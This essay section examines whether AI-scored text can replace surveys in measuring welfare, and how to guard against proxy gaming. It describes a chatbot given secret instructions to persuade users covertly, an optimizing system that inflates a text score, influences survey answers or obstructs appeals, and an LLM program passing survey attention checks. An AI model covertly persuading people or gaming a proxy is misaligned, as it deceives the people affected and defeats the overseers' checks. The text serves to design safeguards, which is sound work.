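In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers changed people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI changed them by 5.9 points more. In a second experiment with real money, canvassers from the same firm raised charitable giving by 6.6 points compared with a control group. The AI's effect was much larger (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0 points). Canvassers may be more persuasive face to face than by text, but a chatbot would also use text.

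People in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 Americans get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

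The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income after five weeks, and the share reached 60% only after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. If people who saw no mention were unaffected, the average effect on the others was 0.034/0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of mentions explains only part of the difference. Another reason is that a passing remark has less effect than a sustained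 argument.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with willing participants probably overstate the danger to democracy. This is reasonable for a topic like basic income, but a system built to make people sound more satisfied would have more opportunities to influence them, because people talk to chatbots about their work, health and relationships all the time.

Small effects also matter more for a welfare score than for an election. If covert persuasion shifted answers to the ladder question by 0.034 standard deviations, the average would rise by about 0.07 steps, based on the spread of answers among the Facebook users in the county study. That is more than one year of the decline among young people in the United States and similar countries. If one open conversation with each person shifted answers by 0.36 standard deviations, the average would rise by 0.8 steps, hiding nearly the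 whole decline while the effect lasted. Nobody has tested whether people's judgments of their own lives are this easy to change, and they may well be more stable than opinions about a policy that few people have thought about.

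## Designs that keep a text score tied to welfare

OpenAI's experience with its flattering update suggests that a system needs checks that don't rely on the signal it was trained to raise. Surveys are the obvious check on a text score, and statisticians know how to combine a small survey with many unreliable predictions.

### Correcting text with a survey

The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate a population's average in two parts:

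estimate = average prediction for everyone + average error among the people surveyed

Suppose 80,000 adults in a city post online, and a model predicts each person's ladder step from their posts. The average prediction is 7.4. The city then surveys 1,000 of these people at random. The model had predicted an average of 7.35 for them, but they report an average of 6.95. A person's error is their survey answer minus the prediction, so the average error is −0.40. Adding this to 7.4 gives a corrected estimate of 7.0.

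The correction removes the average error whatever its cause, so the estimate is right on average even if the model is poor. The model's quality affects only the precision. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

Here n is the 1,000 people surveyed and N is the 80,000 who post, so the second term is tiny. For a survey alone, the variance of the answers replaces the variance of the errors, so text helps to the extent that errors vary less than answers. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed people to classify 449 galaxies to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, but only 189 when they also used a model's predictions.

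The ladder step a person chooses is much harder to predict than the shape of a galaxy. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) finds that adding predictions makes n interviews as informative as n/(1 − R²) interviews alone, where R² is the share of variance in individual answers that the predictions explain. The best model in the county study explained about 7% of the variance in individual Facebook users' life satisfaction. With predictions that accurate, 1,000 interviews are as informative as about 1,070, and the margin of error falls from 0.136 steps to 0.132.

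Wei and Zhu got similar gains without any posts. They predicted answers to 83 questions in two large US surveys from traits that the Census Bureau also records, such as age, education and income. On average, the predictions improved precision as much as adding 7–12% more respondents would for most of their models, and less than 3% for language models that simulated respondents. Since census traits are available anyway, the benefit of posts is only the precision they add beyond those traits. When predictions are inaccurate, the original method can be less precise than the survey alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions a weight that shrinks when they are uninformative.

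The method requires the survey to be a random sample of the population being measured. Suppose the city also has 20,000 adults who never post and whose average is step 5. The true average for all adults is 6.6, but the corrected estimate is still 7.0 because the city surveyed only people who post. Surveying 10,000 people who post would only narrow the interval around 7.0. If the city samples from all adults instead, it can use corrected text for those who post and interviews alone for the rest, which gives 0.8 × 7.0 + 0.2 × 5.0, or 6.6.

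Researchers can partly correct for other imbalances. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to samples that differ from the target population in traits researchers can observe. But if people decline the survey because they are unhappy, researchers cannot detect the gap from the data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of missing data on house prices and found every method biased, including the one that ignored the predictions. It also found that confidence intervals are too narrow when the same answers are used to train the model and to correct it, so the city should use separate answers for each.

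The correction doesn't remove the effect of fake accounts either. If someone adds accounts that raise the average prediction by 0.17 steps, the estimate rises by the same amount, because the survey reaches only real people and their errors haven't changed. The city would have to restrict the predictions to accounts it could link to real residents, and many residents would object.

### One correction for each policy

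A correction that is right for a city as a whole can still mislead a system that chooses between policies. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the correction's formula since the 1970s, and works out what happens when researchers apply it to an experiment. In the hypothetical trial below, the city pays residents of some neighborhoods to post about their good days, and surveys equal numbers of people in the paid and unpaid groups.

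| | Ordinary neighborhoods | Paid neighborhoods |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Average prediction from text | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Average error | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Estimate with a shared correction of −0.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Estimate with separate corrections | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With the shared correction, the payments appear to raise welfare by 0.6 steps. More interviews would not remove this bias, because it is the difference between the two groups' errors. A shared correction moves every policy's score by the same amount, so the system would still pick the policy that inflates the text score most. Separate corrections remove the bias if each group's survey is sound.

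Mozer recommends testing for such errors by applying the method to a case where the true effect must be zero. The city could run it on something the payments can't affect, such as where residents went to school. Mozer also warns that providers update language models without notice. If one version scores the surveyed residents' posts and a later version scores everyone else's, the correction is no longer valid for the later scores.

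Separate corrections are expensive, so the city could afford to check only a few policies a year, while a system can propose a thousand in an afternoon. With answers that vary as much as those in the county study, a trial needs about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 steps. Using text would reduce this to about 1,770. A trial that assigns whole neighborhoods needs more people, because neighbors resemble one another.

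### Recalibrating on a schedule

Even separate corrections go out of date as language and platforms change. The flu estimates suggest how much accuracy regular correction can recover. A model that combined Google Flu Trends with delayed CDC reports had an average error 52% smaller than Flu Trends alone and 25% smaller than a model based on the delayed reports. It also used the recent errors in Google's estimates, which persisted from week to week, so it could subtract much of them. This may be why it did better than the simpler combination that Yang and colleagues tested, which added little to recent CDC figures.

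Sometimes correcting a model isn't enough and it needs replacing. Hoffman and colleagues compared the options for an imaginary data center in New South Wales, using real electricity data from around the time in 1997 when the state joined its grid to Victoria's, which abruptly changed the relation between price and demand. On a monthly bill of about $33 million, the errors added up to $1.26 million with the old model, $0.84 million with a correction from new data, and $0.41 million with a new model. Their decision rule favored correcting the model before the grids joined and replacing it afterwards. A longer character limit or a wave of users leaving a platform would similarly disrupt the relation between a text score and welfare.

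Recalibration doesn't protect the score between surveys. A system that finds a way to inflate the score in February can keep using it until the next survey. The city could let the system adopt new policies only after a survey has checked the previous ones. But with quarterly surveys, the system would make four rounds of decisions a year instead of 52, losing much of the speed that made text attractive.

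### Measures the system never sees

Once survey answers are part of the target, the system has an incentive to influence them too. A city therefore also needs *held-out* measures, outcomes that the system is neither shown nor rewarded for.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to improve users' wellbeing, recommends asking consenting users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate models and later, once the answers are validated, to train them. That order is sensible, but a measure is no longer held out once a model trains on it, so developers would then need another for evaluation. A measure also becomes a weaker check when people test many options against it, even if no model trains on it. If a city tries 20 useless policies and keeps any that pass a test with a 5% false positive rate, there is a 64%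 chance that at least one will pass.

Deaths are much harder to fake than survey answers, but a city-wide total can obscure a large increase in deaths within a small group. In a city where about 1,000 people die each year, the total varies by around 60 in either direction through chance alone. Suppose 200 residents receive home care and 20 of them die in a normal year. If closing the service doubled that to 40, the city's total would rise to 1,020, which is within its normal variation, but the increase would be obvious among the 200 clients. Officials therefore need to track deaths among the people a policy affects as well as in the whole population.

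Trials also need to follow people for long enough. In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) retells an account by YouTube's head of engineering of what happened when YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one whose preview image showed a baby in a pot on the stove. Watch time had fallen by half a percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than before. The change would have failed a three-week trial judged on watch time. Watch time isn't the same as welfare, but effects on welfare can take just as long to appear.

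### Limits on the system

A city can also restrict the system by rejecting any policy that lowers one of several measures, however much the policy raises the text score. If one measure had come from yearly interviews with home care clients, this rule would have blocked the closure in the earlier example. The measures must have different errors, though. If four scores each correlate with welfare at .71 and their errors are unrelated, their average correlates with welfare at .89. If the errors correlate with one another at .9, the average reaches only .72. Happiness, life satisfaction and anxiety scores from the same tweets are close to the second case.

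Another option is to cap how far policy can move at once. If no service could lose more than 5% of its budget in a year, the home care closure would take 20 years, and surveys would have many chances to detect the harm. But a small change doesn't always have small effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a large short-video platform showed users sleep reminders to reduce late-night viewing. The campaign altered the ranking of only about 0.25% of the videos recommended to them each day. Late-night use and overall use both rose and stayed higher. The evidence suggests that the recommendation algorithm learned from users' reactions and reversed the campaign's intended effect. A cap should therefore apply to measured effects as well as the size of the change.

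The system's target can also include a penalty for departing from familiar behavior, which builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee. In the earlier example of a city with ten policies, the target could be the gain in the average score minus χ², which measures how much the mix of policies has changed. The system then does best by raising the score by 0.5 standard deviations, and with an r of .64, welfare rises by 0.32 standard deviations. Without the penalty, welfare could fall by nearly a full standard deviation. The penalty also rules out policies that the city has never used, so the city would have to introduce those through a randomized trial with its own survey.

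A ban on acting through the measured channel addresses the cheapest form of manipulation. The system could not pay for posts, decide which posts people see or send chatbots to talk residents into a better mood. In the earlier example with a $10 million budget, a ban that worked would move all the money from promoting cheerful expression to improving welfare, which would rise by 0.10 steps instead of not at all. It is hard to decide what the ban should cover, because a fireworks display, for example, changes what people post but also gives some people enjoyment. A social media company cannot adopt the ban, since its system mainly ranks posts, so the measure has to come from outside the platform.

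Facebook tried something like this with its 2018 ranking change. Stray reports that the company told investors it would ask a panel of thousands of people which content they found most meaningful, on the platform or off it. A model then predicted which posts would lead to meaningful interactions. Related changes to video recommendations in late 2017 had cut time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, so the company was willing to give up some engagement. But Stray points out that the system could not observe the effects on wellbeing, because they occurred outside Facebook.

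Stray proposes a four-step process in which a company identifies and involves the community that its system affects, chooses a measure of wellbeing, uses it to judge managers or direct the algorithm, and adapts to what happens. Managers can make changes that an algorithm can't, such as replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one, but judging them by the measure also gives them a reason to game it. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* describes a similar feedback loop, which its authors developed with members of their own university during the Covid pandemic. Involving people helps most with what a score omits, since a home care client can mention the service in a meeting even if she never posts about it online. Stray leaves open how best to organize participation and how it would affect a company's business.

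The last safeguard is to limit the system to recommending policies, let officials decide, and give residents a right of appeal. An official can weigh the loss to 200 people against a slightly better park for 800, which an average can't do. This works for a few decisions a month, but with thousands, officials would probably approve most of them unread. Appeals bring in information that the posts lack, but people who are too ill to post may also be too ill to appeal, so someone has to contact them. The city should also keep the number of appeals out of the system's target, or the system could improve its results by making appeals harder to file.

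### When the surveys are wrong

Nearly all of these remedies rely on surveys, which can be biased by who answers. Suppose a tenth of the people a city invites agree to answer, and answering has a correlation of .05 with life satisfaction. Meng's formula gives an error of .05 × √(0.9/0.1) × 2.2, or 0.33 steps. A text score corrected with this survey would be off by the same amount, but its margin of error would be only 0.13 steps. A constant error cancels out when the city compares two years or two groups in a trial. It doesn't cancel if the policy changes who answers, for example because people who have taken over a relative's care no longer have time for interviews.

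Frequent surveys make this worse. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news recommendation platform that surveyed its readers weekly. The team used one question per topic to keep the surveys short, but very few readers took part.

People also use scales differently. One person may reserve step 10 for a perfect life while another chooses it after a good week, and Iacus and colleagues say that translation and national habits of answering also cause errors between countries. A system could exploit this by publicizing how badly other cities are doing, so that residents move from step 6 to step 7 although nothing in their lives has changed. Researchers can partly check for this by asking everyone to rate the life of the same imaginary person. If that rating rises too, the residents' standards have probably shifted. Iacus and colleagues also note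 that survey interviewers usually finish within a month or two, so one election or recession can affect the result for a whole year, whereas posts cover all twelve months.

The newest problem is that software can answer surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that uses a language model to pose as a respondent, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such responses would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The demonstration didn't measure how many answers in real panels come from machines. The danger is greatest in paid online panels that anyone can join. Surveys sent to randomly selected addresses are safer because nobody can create extra invitations, but a recipient can still have a chatbot fill in the form.

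Such answers would distort the survey. Wei and Zhu cite research from 2026 in which AI-generated survey data looked realistic but failed to reproduce the distributions and associations found among real people. If language models wrote both the posts and the survey answers, the two might agree closely. The correction would then be near zero even though the score no longer measured anyone's welfare. This is a good reason to pay for in-person interviews when a decision is important.

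### Complement or substitute

The argument for replacing surveys with text starts from these weaknesses. Surveys are also getting harder and more expensive to run, while text is cheap and includes places and weeks that no survey covered.

Wei and Zhu, by contrast, argue that AI predictions can add to surveys but not replace them, because the predictions' error can only be measured against real answers. Iacus and colleagues likewise regard their Twitter index as a complement to surveys.

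How much text adds to a survey depends on the task. For estimating one city's average life satisfaction, it added about as much information as 70 extra interviews for every 1,000 conducted. At $50 an interview, those 70 would cost $3,500, which hardly justifies reading 80,000 people's posts or giving anyone a reason to manipulate those posts. Text is more useful for mapping differences between counties. Under Wei and Zhu's formula, applied to counties instead of people, a survey of 100 random counties combined with census figures on income and education is about as informative as a survey of 153 counties alone. Adding tweets raises the equivalent to 173 counties. The gain could be larger still for daily mood, since few countries survey it every day.

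The case for replacing surveys with text is weakest when a system acts on the score. To choose safely between policies, the city needs a separate survey for each, and the text adds little to those surveys. Without them, the city can't tell from the text whether a policy helps people or changes what they write.

Text could still help the city decide which policies to test. If it has 100 ideas and can afford ten trials, it could run small pilots and shortlist the ideas that most improve the text score. This should work better than choosing at random, even if the score correlates only weakly with welfare, as long as most of the ideas weren't designed to raise the score. The trials would then expose the policies that had only changed the posts. But if the system could invent policies aimed at the score, those would fill the shortlist, and the city would spend its whole survey budget rejecting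 them.
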